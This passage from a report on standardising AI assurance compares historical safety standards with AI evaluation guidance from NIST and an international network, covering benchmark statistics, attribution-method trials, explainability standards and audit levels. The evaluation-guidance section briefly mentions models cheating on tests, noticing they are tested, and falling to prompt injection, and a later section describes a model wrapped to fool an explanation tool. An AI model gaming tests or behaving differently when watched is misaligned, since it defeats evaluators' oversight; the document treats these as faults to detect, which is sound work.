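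More than a decade later, Graydon and Holloway accepted in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, but said that people still knew little about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. Engineers often treat conformity to a standard as an argument that the software is fit for use. The good record could equally be due to cautious companies, backup systems, well-trained pilots or regulators who ask awkward questions.

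Graydon and Holloway (2015) report on a May 2014 workshop about how researchers could assess these standards. If every airliner's software has to satisfy DO-178, researchers have no comparison group of similar software that followed another method. They can run controlled experiments on small programs, but may not learn much about large ones from them. Some safety engineers also think the standards concentrate on the wrong problem, because most accidents involving software start with a bad requirement that the programmers implemented correctly.

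Aviation may still have been right not to wait, since aircraft makers were going to use software anyway and a shared process at least gave regulators something to inspect. The mistake was to make the techniques compulsory without arranging to find out which ones helped. Changing them later was possible but slow. The next revision, DO-178C, came out in 2011, 19 years after DO-178B.

### Encryption: a contest in the open

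By the mid-1990s the American government's encryption standard, DES, was nearly twenty years old and its keys were too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Many outsiders also suspected that DES had a hidden weakness, because IBM had developed it in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency and the two had kept some of the reasons for its design secret.

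The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, chose its replacement differently:

1. In January 1997 NIST announced that it wanted a new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and asked the public to comment on the requirements.
2. In September it invited entries. Each had to encrypt data in blocks of 128 bits, accept keys of three set lengths and be free for anyone to use if it won.
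3. In August 1998 NIST published 15 candidates, from 12 countries, and asked everyone to attack them.
4. A year later it cut the list to five finalists and asked for more attacks.
5. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The final standard followed in November 2001.

The contest worked partly because everyone agreed on what counted as a weakness. A cipher is broken, at least in theory, if someone can recover the key with less work than trying every possible key. The contest also gave the best critics a reason to take part, since each team gained by finding faults in its rivals' designs. At the first conference, cryptographers including designers of two other entries found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's candidate.

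Nobody could break any of the finalists, so researchers attacked weakened versions. These ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and the number of rounds an attack can defeat gives a rough idea of the safety margin. By 2000 the best attacks reached 7 of Rijndael's 10 rounds (with the shortest key) but only 9 of the 32 in Serpent, another finalist. This evidence narrowed the field, but NIST still had to weigh extra security against speed. It judged both ciphers secure enough and preferred Rijndael for its speed and low memory use.

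The contest also failed to correct a wrong assumption about how computers behave, despite three years of public attacks by leading experts. NIST's final report treated looking up values in a table, which most fast versions of Rijndael do, as safe from attackers who time the computation. But computers fetch some table entries faster than others, and in 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered a key from a server by measuring these differences. The mathematics of the cipher was unharmed, and programmers could fix the problem by writing the software differently.

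NIST let people switch gradually. It kept triple DES, which applies the old cipher three times, as an approved alternative, and allowed people to encrypt with it until the end of 2023. Programmers can change a cipher if they have planned for it, but nobody can re-encrypt messages that a spy has already copied.

### How well do these cases fit AI?

| Field | Could people observe harm? | Could they test the candidates against each other? | Could they reverse the choice? |
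|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes, immediately | Yes, with test boilers and water pressure | Yes, by revising the code |
| Power reactors | Slowly, since accidents were rare and costs took years to emerge | Barely, because each trial needed a reactor | Only at great expense |
| Safety-critical software | Sometimes, but accidents were rare and had several causes | Partly, on small programs or existing code | Yes, but revisions took many years |
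| Encryption | Often not, because successful spies keep quiet | Yes, by attacking them | Yes, over many years, except for messages already copied |
| AI assurance | Some harms, though often without a clear cause | Yes for faults that testers can plant, but hardly for rare catastrophes | Fairly easily now, less so once laws and contracts name a method |

Visible harm was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good standard. Boilers exploded in plain sight, yet factories had no code until the twentieth century. Cryptographers settled on a good cipher in less than four years, even though hardly anyone can see a spy read an encrypted message. Their ability to attack the candidate ciphers directly, without waiting for a disaster, mattered more than visible harm. Some AI assurance methods can also be attacked directly, and researchers have begun to try contests and blind tests on them.

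Boilers are a poor guide to how quickly AI should standardise. A boiler explosion is obvious, but a patient who dies after a triage model underrates her symptoms may look like any other patient who arrived too late. The physics of steam also does not change, so the pressure test of 1852 still worked on boilers designed decades later. ASME took about four years to write its first code. In that time an AI developer might replace its model several times, and a test that challenged the first version could be trivial for the last. This is a reason to keep particular test questions out of a standard, but a much weaker reason to leave under-triage undefined, because patients' needs do not change with each new model.

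Lock-in through equipment is a smaller danger for AI safety testing than it was for reactors. A laboratory can run two safety tests on the same model in a day, and can drop one without abandoning an investment the size of a power station. The risk that rules will favour an established method is more relevant, because it depends on what regulators write rather than on construction costs.

AES may make convergence look easier than it is. Every copy of a cipher works in the same way, so an attack found in Israel is just as valid in Japan. An AI model's behaviour varies with its instructions, its tools and the person using it, and people do not agree on a definition of unsafe behaviour that covers all of these. A contest to find planted faults could have clear winners, but the winning method might be good only at finding the kinds of fault that people know how to plant. Bernstein's attack suggests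 that a contest can overlook a kind of fault even in a field with much clearer definitions.

Safety-critical software is the closest match to AI safety assurance. Its standards govern methods of assurance, its worst failures are rare, and engineers had to start before they had good evidence. It also shows that a regulator could act differently by comparing results before requiring a method everywhere. For example, a health service that plans to require one test for all triage models could introduce the requirement in half its regions first, keep the existing arrangements in the others, and count missed emergencies in both for a year. It can't make that comparison once every hospital has to use the test.

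## On what have experts and public institutes already agreed?

By 2023, experts largely agreed on what kinds of safety work AI developers should do. That year Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 specialists at leading AI companies, universities and civil society groups about 50 proposed practices, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with all 50. Support was strongest, at 98%, for assessing a model's risks before release, testing it for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit it, restricting how people may use it, and red teaming.

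This agreement is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose whom to invite, mostly from a community already worried about advanced AI, and people with no interest in such practices were presumably less likely to reply. The proposals were also short, so two respondents could both strongly support outside audits while one imagined a week of access to the model and the other an inspection of the whole company. Of the five levels of agreement (vocabulary, aims, process, technique and acceptance criterion), the survey mainly shows agreement on process.

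In May 2026, a larger group of more than 100 people from 13 countries, including researchers from China and the United States, met in Singapore and agreed on what safety researchers should work on next. Their priorities included tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and safeguards that users can't easily remove from openly released models. The organisers revised the list over several rounds to keep what most participants could accept, so the list doesn't show where they disagreed.

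The participants also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers had too little incentive to use them. They considered the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images fairly mature, and said it still lacks standardisation, adoption and safeguards that survive tampering. They called AI auditing immature. The case for a common method is therefore stronger in some parts of AI safety than in others.

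### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

Governments have gone into more detail about testing. The international network that ran the joint testing exercises consists of institutes from nine countries and the EU (China is not a member). Its members met company researchers in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight points of agreement the following February. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sets them out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

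| Point of agreement | What evaluators should do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what a test is for before designing it | Process |
| Transparency | Report methods fully enough for others to repeat the test | Process |
| Suitable performance level | Measure a model at its best or in normal use, depending on the purpose | Process |
| Quality assurance | Check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts | Process |
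| Separate reporting | Describe each test on its own | Process |
| Clear headlines | Make the main findings comprehensible to non-specialists | Process |
| Validity | Give margins of error and imitate real conditions of use | Partly technique |
| Languages and cultures | Consider whether the model works as well, and as safely, in different places | Aims |

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes this consensus as "preliminary". The members left five questions open:

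- Does a test need a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when they are short of money, people or time?
- What should they publish, and what should they keep secret?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, and not only the model inside it?

The last question matters most to a hospital, because the triage system it buys comes with a screen and instructions and is used by a nurse. The members agreed that evaluators should test such systems, but did not agree on how to do so.

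Individual members have since published their own answers, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises several. France's institute, for example, tells evaluators to start from the decision the results will inform, and to run a quick test before an expensive one. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default, except for dangerous data, methods for getting round safeguards, and many of the test questions, since developers could train on those questions.

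The network agreed that outsiders should be able to repeat a test, but keeping the questions secret makes this hard. Canada's institute suggests that impartial bodies could hold the questions and run the tests, much as NIST now does in the blind testing programme described in MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. There is still disagreement about how many questions to keep secret.

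### What the network asks an evaluator to do

The network completed its first guidance in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring, often by another language model. An evaluator with a triage model would proceed roughly as follows:

1. *Purpose.* Write down why the test is necessary and exactly what it should measure, such as under-triage of adults, and what it leaves out.
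2. *Choice of test.* Survey the public benchmarks and read some of their questions. Avoid any that are too easy or too hard to separate the models, and consider whether the models may have seen the questions in training.
3. *Scoring.* Decide whether software can score the answers without distorting what the test measures. If a language model acts as judge, compare its labels with people's on a representative sample.
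4. *Tuning.* Adjust the prompts and settings until the model performs at the level that the purpose calls for. Use two to five questions for first experiments and 70–80% of the questions for tuning. Keep the other 20–30% unseen until the final run.
5. *Records.* Note the model's version and provider, its settings, and whether its safeguards were on.
6. *Running.* Start with a small run to catch bugs. Then put each question to the model several times and keep complete logs.
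7. *Checking.* Read transcripts, especially of failures. Look for misunderstood instructions, cheating (such as searching for the answers online) and remarks that suggest the model knows it is being tested. Report margins of error.

Parts of this are specific enough to change results. If evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions that they report, the score will be too high, and the network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Reserving separate questions for the final run avoids the problem but makes the result less precise. A 100-question benchmark would leave about 25 questions for that run, and a score of 83% on those would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The network acknowledges in a footnote that the percentages for dividing the questions are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

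Elsewhere the guidance leaves hard decisions open. Evaluators have to check the judge against human annotators, but the network doesn't say how much disagreement should lead them to reject it, although the judges in its own joint exercises often disagreed with the annotators. The glossary describes preregistration as best practice, with the experiments and a draft report approved before anyone uses the model, yet none of the steps in the guidance includes it.

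The network also lets evaluators choose whether to give every model the same prompts or to find the best prompts for each, because the two approaches measure different things. Two laboratories could therefore follow all seven steps and still rank the same models differently.

The guidance does not cover building new tests or interpreting results. It also leaves out several kinds of evaluation:

- red teaming, including automatic tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests
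- tests of agents
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to do something, not whether it can
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with, say, an internet search
- assessments that need specialist knowledge
- tests in open-ended, real-world settings

Much of what people mean by "safety" is on this list. The guidance doesn't cover any of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, or the refusal tests that ranked small models so differently. It would help a hospital measure how accurately a model triages patients, but not how well an agent resists prompt injection.

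The network says that many of its practices apply to agents too, and UK AISI expects the next guidance to pay particular attention to them. For uplift studies, NIST published a draft on 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.)

### What does a score of 83% mean?

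The network built its guidance on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced on 30 January 2026. The draft is voluntary and covers three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST called the practices preliminary and asked readers which were already established and which were only emerging.

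A companion report, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), distinguishes two things a score could measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have contained. A hospital usually wants to know generalized accuracy, because its future patients will not be the ones in the test.

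The best estimate may be the same for both, but the margin of error is not. Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model always gets 74 of them right, always gets 8 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 18, so its average score is 74 + 9 = 83%. Two kinds of variation affect the result:

- W is the variation within questions, which comes from the model's inconsistency. A question that the model gets right with probability p contributes p(1 − p). Only the 18 uncertain questions contribute anything, so W = 18 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.045.
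- B is the variation between questions, which comes from some being harder than others. It is the average squared distance of each question's p from 0.83, or about 0.096.

With n questions and k attempts at each, the 95% margin of error for generalized accuracy is approximately:

1.96 × √(B/n + W/(nk))

For benchmark accuracy, B drops out, because the questions are fixed.

| Test | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
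|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one attempt each | ±4.2 points | ±7.4 points |
| 100 questions, ten attempts each | ±1.3 points | ±6.2 points |
| 400 questions of the same mix, one attempt each | ±2.1 points | ±3.7 points |

Repeating the test ten times gives a precise estimate of accuracy on these 100 questions but little more information about accuracy for the next patient, which the evaluator needs more questions to estimate. Evaluators who don't say which of the two they mean can therefore publish a margin of error that is much too narrow or needlessly wide.

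The distinction also affects comparisons between models. ISED warns that a model scoring 87 out of 100 may be no better than one scoring 83. The evidence is unconvincing even in the case most favourable to the second model, where it gets the same 83 questions right and four more. If two equally good models differed on four questions, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the same model got all four right.

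Keller and colleagues recommend a type of statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins of error than the usual methods, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It can also reveal differences that an average doesn't show. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of reasoning problems. The models tended to get a given word problem about tables consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same logic problem varied more.

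But no formula can extend a result to questions unlike those in the test. If a triage benchmark includes only adult cases, neither kind of accuracy applies to children.

### What critics want to add

Two detailed comments on the NIST draft accept most of its practices but object to what it leaves unmeasured. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent is reliable. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks may fail on the same 30% every time, in which case a company can avoid giving it those tasks. Or it may fail on a different 30% each time, which is much harder to guard against.

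The Princeton team tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability barely improved. The researchers want evaluators to run every task several times, reword the instructions, introduce faults, ask the agent how confident it is, and report the worst failures as well as the average.

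They are recommending their own framework, and they call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. But the network's joint test of hacking ability supports their argument for repeat runs, since results often changed from one attempt to the next. The network's July guidance recommends repeat runs but treats the number of runs as a trade-off against the budget, which the Princeton team had criticised NIST for doing.

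The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) comes from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups. The alliance applied the draft in a test of whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different homes. It found that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. A team that does not think of discrimination at that point can carry out every later step well and still miss it. People who checked the raw data also found invented content and broken prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

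The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare to test whether a model answers identical requests differently for people from different demographic groups, and whether it produces worse outcomes for some demographic groups overall. Such tests would matter in triage, where a model could underestimate the urgency of 4% of all urgent patients but 12% of those from one ethnic group. Some of the groups' proposals would require these tests, which a voluntary document cannot do.

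Comments on the draft closed on 31 March. The network's July guidance still cites the initial draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. In August NIST published a draft of a more general framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Organisations would follow the same four stages to design their own assessments, but each would choose its own techniques.

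### Easy agreement and useful agreement

Some of these principles, such as clear objectives and understandable findings, were easy to agree on because nobody holds the opposite view. A principle is more useful if it rules out something that people currently do. Requiring margins of error would do this, since most articles on benchmarks omit them. Separate reporting would rule out a single safety score that averages a model's refusals with its resistance to planted instructions. Checking the judge's ratings against human ratings would rule out any leaderboard that relies on one unchecked language model.

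These would be real improvements if evaluators made them, but nobody has to, and there seems to be no count of how many do.

Experts and public institutes agree most on process, but even their vocabulary differs in places. NIST, which represents the United States in the network, uses "performance optimisation" for what the network calls "capability elicitation". The network also uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others use it for the whole activity. On aims, experts share a broad list of dangers, but the two comments show that they still disagree about what a good test should measure. On technique, agreement has begun with automatic tests of what models can do, though these can still use different prompts and judges.

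The institutes have started to describe how to carry out one kind of test, but there is no agreed pass mark yet. The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so a hospital could follow every step and still not know whether 83% is good enough. American steamboat inspections had a similar gap until Congress specified the test and the pass mark in 1852.

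## By what means can standards bodies narrow the choice of methods?

The evaluation institutes have not specified which technique an evaluator should use or what result counts as safe enough. Standards bodies could go further, although most of what ISO, IEC, IEEE and NIST publish is voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. They have seven main ways to narrow the choice, listed roughly in order of how much choice each removes.

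| Means | What it fixes | What the body has to know first | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | The meaning of terms such as "under-triage" | How people already use the words | Every choice of method |
| Reporting rules | What developers disclose about a test | Which details change the result | Which test they run |
| Process requirements | The steps, and who answers for them | Which steps people skip, and what goes wrong | The technique at each step |
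| Trials in several laboratories | Which methods give correct, repeatable answers | Cases with a known answer | The choice between methods that pass |
| Shared blind test data | The cases and the scoring | Whether the cases resemble real use | Everything that the cases do not cover |
| Open contests | A winner or a shortlist | What counts as winning | Whether the winner works outside the contest |
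| A required minimum method | One result that everybody reports | Whether the method works well enough to impose | Any extra methods |

The means lower in the table generally need more evidence. A committee can define "under-triage" by finding out how people use the term, but if it makes a method compulsory without knowing whether the method works, it repeats the mistake of the aviation software standards.

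### Agreeing on words, reports and steps

In November 2025, European standards bodies adopted an international vocabulary for transparency, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), which sorts the kinds of information people may need about an AI system. The wording of such documents can determine what counts as success. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield et al., 2021) describes a draft IEEE standard that defines explainability as how far non-experts can see a system's internal state and decision-making. In a March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC (2025) defined it as the property that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. A chart that only data scientists can read could make a triage model explainable to them under the ISO/IEC definition, but it would not count under the IEEE draft.

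The ISO/IEC draft also separates two things people usually call an explanation: a rationale, which identifies what actually affected the decision, and a justification, which is information that would be enough to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a triage model rates a woman as urgent because she came by ambulance, but the reason shown on the screen is her dangerously low blood pressure. That reason is a good justification but a false rationale, and under the draft's definitions a justification counts as an explanation. The vocabulary doesn't forbid this, but a hospital can use these terms to ask which kind of explanation it is buying.

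Reporting rules are based on evidence about what changes a result. For example, changing the baseline can change which feature an attribution method ranks first, so a rule could require developers to state the baseline. NIST's draft AI 800-2 contains similar advice for benchmarks. Such rules make published results easier to check, but developers can still leave out results they don't like.

Process requirements can be almost as loose, as the auditor's complaint about ISO/IEC 42001 showed. A standards body can tighten them by asking for evidence of each step. For example, instead of only telling laboratories to check the judge model against people, it could require them to have two clinicians label 200 answers and to publish how often the judge disagreed with them. Laboratories would then have far fewer choices, though they could still choose different judges.

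### A trial of three attribution methods in ten laboratories

Laboratories that test food or drinking water validate a method by sending identical samples to several sites and comparing the results. An AI version would send out models instead of samples. The organisers would know the right answers because they had built the models.

This is attractive for explanation methods because researchers otherwise have to score them indirectly. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) note that measures of a model's accuracy are well established, but those for an explanation's accuracy are still in development.

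Suppose a standards body wants to compare three attribution methods, A, B and C. The trial could run as follows:

1. *Choose a question.* "Does this triage model rely on an administrative detail, and if so, which one?" has a right answer. "Which feature matters most?" does not.
2. *Build the models.* Train 100 models that receive ten medical inputs and ten administrative ones, such as the day of the week or arrival by ambulance. Half of them should rely on one administrative detail and half on none. Training may not produce the intended result, so the organisers change each detail for thousands of patients and see how many ratings change. They keep only the models with a clear answer.
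3. *Write the instructions.* Agree with each method's inventors on the software, the settings and how high an administrative detail has to score before a laboratory reports it. The inventors then can't blame a bad result on misuse.
4. *Fix the rule for dropping a method.* Publish it before anyone sees a result.
5. *Run the trial blind.* Ten laboratories apply all three methods to all 100 models without knowing the answers. They then repeat the work on the same models under new names.

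A laboratory is right about a model if it names the correct detail, or reports none when there is none. Always reporting "none" would score 50%. With invented figures, the first run might look like this:

| Method | Average score | Lowest laboratory | Highest laboratory | Standard deviation between laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 87% | 92% | 1.6 points |
| B | 88% | 78% | 97% | 7.1 points |
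| C | 70% | 68% | 72% | 1.5 points |

Method C gives the most consistent results, but they are wrong for 30% of the models. It would have come first if the trial had checked only whether laboratories agreed with each other.

Method B needs better instructions. Suppose its score has a standard deviation of 2 points when the same laboratory repeats the work. Variances add, so variation within a laboratory accounts for only 2² = 4 of the total variance of 7.1², or about 50, and differences between laboratories account for the other 46. Perhaps the instructions named "the average patient" as the baseline, and some laboratories averaged all patients while others averaged only the healthy ones. The standards body should specify which patients to average and test B again. B's best score was better than any laboratory's score for A, so dropping B now could mean losing the best of the three methods.

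The case against C is stronger, but the body should check that its poor score isn't peculiar to these 100 models. Suppose A is right and C wrong on 25 models, and C is right and A wrong on 5. A leads by 20 points, and the 95% margin of error for similar models is approximately:

1.96 × √((0.25 + 0.05 − 0.20²) / 100) ≈ 0.10

A's true lead over C is therefore probably between 10 and 30 points. If the published rule was to drop any method that trails by more than 5 points even at the low end of the range, C is dropped, because it trails by 10 points there.

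The organisers should still look at the five models that only C got right. If the five have nothing in common, C's results on them were probably due to chance. If all five rely on the ambulance detail only at night, C may catch a kind of fault that A misses. A second trial with more models of that kind would then show whether to keep C as an extra check.

A hospital would hardly need an attribution method for a model with 20 inputs, because it could answer this trial's question by changing each input in turn, as the organisers did. Nobody can do that for every pixel of a scan and every combination of pixels. The trial is still useful, because a method that fails where people can check the answer deserves little trust where they can't. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a method that works on small models may fail on large ones. Later rounds would therefore need larger models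 with planted faults.

The trial should also include models designed to conceal their faults, because a method that works only on models without such concealment would be of limited use to an auditor. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a developer wraps a biased model in code that recognises the artificial cases an explanation tool such as LIME creates. The code gives unbiased answers to those cases and biased ones to real people.

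### NIST's blind tests

A standards body can also withhold test cases from developers. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have never seen. Anyone can submit a model or offer a suitable dataset with a task. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises to use the same data and measures for every model in a test and to publish each model's scores with their uncertainty.

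Under this arrangement, a group of hospitals could supply past triage cases and learn how leading models perform on patients like theirs, without running the test themselves. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency will protect submitted data and models as controlled information. In the early phases, though, it will choose datasets partly for how easily it can add them.

The programme is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks test how well models do useful work, but not whether they refuse harmful requests or resist planted instructions. NIST also warns that results on these few tasks may not carry over to new ones. Because companies volunteer their models, a company that expects a bad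 score can choose not to take part.

Blind data can serve safety tests too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. The questions concern chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, and the developers withheld the data to keep it out of models' training. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half of the questions accurately and usually answered even those they identified as potentially dangerous.

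However, keeping test cases secret doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. If a triage test included only adults, a model could get a misleadingly good score even if it had never seen the questions. Outsiders also can't check secret data for such gaps, so they have to trust whoever holds it.

A public agency can lose the freedom to publish its results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told NIST's AI centre in 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented an executive order. The centre continued testing models internally. AITE belongs to a different part of NIST, so the instruction did not directly concern it. But a similar order would remove most of AITE's value, because the programme exists to give the public comparable results.

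### Contests and compulsory methods

In an open contest, anyone can enter a method or attack other entries, as cryptographers did before NIST chose AES. Organisers could base a contest on the 100 models from the laboratory trial, publishing half for practice and keeping the rest for the final. Entrants could also earn points by building a model that fools a rival's method, which would give the people who best understand these methods a reason to expose their weaknesses.

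A contest produces a winner even if every entry is poor, so the organisers need to set a minimum score in advance and be willing to award nothing. They also need a separate prize for each question, because a method that is good at finding shortcuts may be bad at showing how a patient's rating would change with age.

The strongest measure is to require one method and let developers add others. This addresses the problem of developers choosing a favourable test. In the earlier example of ten tests, it would cut an unsafe model's chance of approval from about 40% to at most 5%, however many other results the developer reports.

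The usual worry about a compulsory test is that manufacturers will do only what it requires. Once a triage model has passed, its manufacturer has less reason to pay for another test. The test may also remain compulsory after it has stopped being useful. A standards body can reduce this second risk by accepting any method that does at least as well as the required one in the same laboratory trial. Inventors of a new method would then know what result they had to match, and regulators wouldn't have to rewrite their rules each time somebody succeeded. The body would have to keep building new models for the trial, because inventors could tune their methods to the old ones.

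### Do the explainability standards recommend a technique?

Explainability is a good test of how far standards bodies have narrowed the choice of methods, because practitioners have dozens to choose from and several bodies have written about them. So far, none of the main documents specifies which to use.

Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, examined policies and standards from the EU, the US and the UK and found mostly coarse requirements. Researchers had not agreed on what makes an explanation valid, and policies often left the choice of method to the company providing the system. A company with little interest in explaining its system could pick the easiest method, or one that highlighted the parts that looked good. But Nannini and colleagues thought that nobody could yet write a complete standard, because methods for some of the explanations people needed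 might not exist.

The American contribution dates from 2021. Phillips and colleagues, writing for NIST, proposed that an explainable system should follow four principles:

- *Explanation*: it gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand them.
- *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect how the system reached its output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

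The principles separate questions that buyers could easily confuse. A triage model that explained every decision with "the patient seems unwell" would satisfy the first principle and perhaps the second, but probably not the third. Phillips and colleagues describe LIME, SHAP and other techniques without recommending any, and say that their principles are not about algorithms. They also let the required accuracy of an explanation vary with the audience, because a full account of a model may be too complicated for a nurse to use.

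The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe became IEEE 7001, which IEEE (2021) lists as active. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users of a robot, a manual is enough for level 1 and an interactive visualisation for level 2. At levels 3 and 4, the robot has to answer questions such as "Why did you do that?" and "What would you do if I fell?" For accident investigators, level 1 requires a recording device, and level 4 requires a record of the reasons for the system's main decisions.

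An assessor can check these requirements, which makes the standard more demanding than a list of principles. But the minimum is very low. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with only a user manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues say that simply calling such a system "compliant" would be misleading, and that its developer should report the level for every group.

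The draft specifies what a system must be able to explain but not how. Winfield and colleagues count this as a limitation, and add that some of the higher levels require techniques that were not yet ready to use. Still, leaving the method open lets a developer replace a poor technique without a change to the standard. An assessor may, however, check only whether the robot answers "Why did you do that?" and not whether the answer is true. The draft does require information to be honest, but an honest developer can use an inaccurate explanation method without knowing it.

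The most detailed catalogue is TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025. It is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or when they can't yet agree on a full international standard. TS 6254 covers what different people need from explanations and sorts explanation methods by properties such as audience, scope and form. Some methods analyse a finished model from outside, while others build models that people can read directly. An annex discusses dangers such as confirmation bias and overly persuasive explanations.

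Its introduction offers a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches" that people can use to comply with regulations. This should help a hospital work out what kind of explanation it needs. But such a long list also lets a manufacturer pick a recognised method that makes its product look good, and cite an international document to support the choice. IEEE (2024) approved a similar guide, IEEE 2894, which describes types of explanation method, where each applies and how to evaluate them.

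IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), a stricter document still in development, would define what a system must do to count as partially or fully explainable. IEEE authorised the project in February 2021, and Nannini and colleagues expected the result by July 2024. The authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2025, and the committee renewed it that November under the title IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The slow progress is a poor sign for anyone who hopes a committee will settle the question, although the committee may be right to wait for better evidence.

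Standards for a single industry can be more specific. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case and lists many topics for the developer to consider. Some are compulsory, others can be left out if the developer gives a good reason, and the rest are suggestions. An independent assessor then checks the work. A similar list for triage models could include nurses lowering correct ratings, the hazard missing from the earlier example of a safety case.

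Even UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for safety or specify the technique for producing each piece of evidence. It improves on the explainability documents by limiting what developers may ignore, but two developers could still support the same claim with tests that would give conflicting results on the same system. A triage standard could go further because it would cover fewer products. It could define an urgent case, set the size of the test and specify who labels the answers, none of which would make sense for every autonomous machine.

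### Grading the depth of an audit

Another proposal would standardise how much confidence an audit provides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation.

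| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | A baseline for developers of frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Greater assurance than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

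The levels would stop a company from presenting a brief review of its documents as a deep investigation. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each conclusion, so that it lapses when the facts behind it change, such as when a company replaces its model. They also want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

The levels leave the choice of technique largely to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process but think auditors should choose the specific methods, because a company could otherwise prepare for the test. That is reasonable, but two auditors working at AAL-2 could use different tests and reach opposite conclusions. A higher level may also add less safety than expected, as the comparison of level A and level B code on the C-130J showed.

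A standards body could check this by giving auditors a mock company with planted problems, such as a test result that managers hid. If auditors at AAL-2 found no more problems than those at AAL-1, the additional access would not be worth much. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, which is a particular reason to run such a check before governments require the higher levels for public contracts.

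### A board that keeps revising the rules

Any of these means could lock in a method that soon goes out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that creating audit standards is "actively harmful" under present conditions, because it produces many inconsistent documents that people ignore. They propose a permanent board that would keep updating the standards and the methods, as accounting boards do for company accounts.

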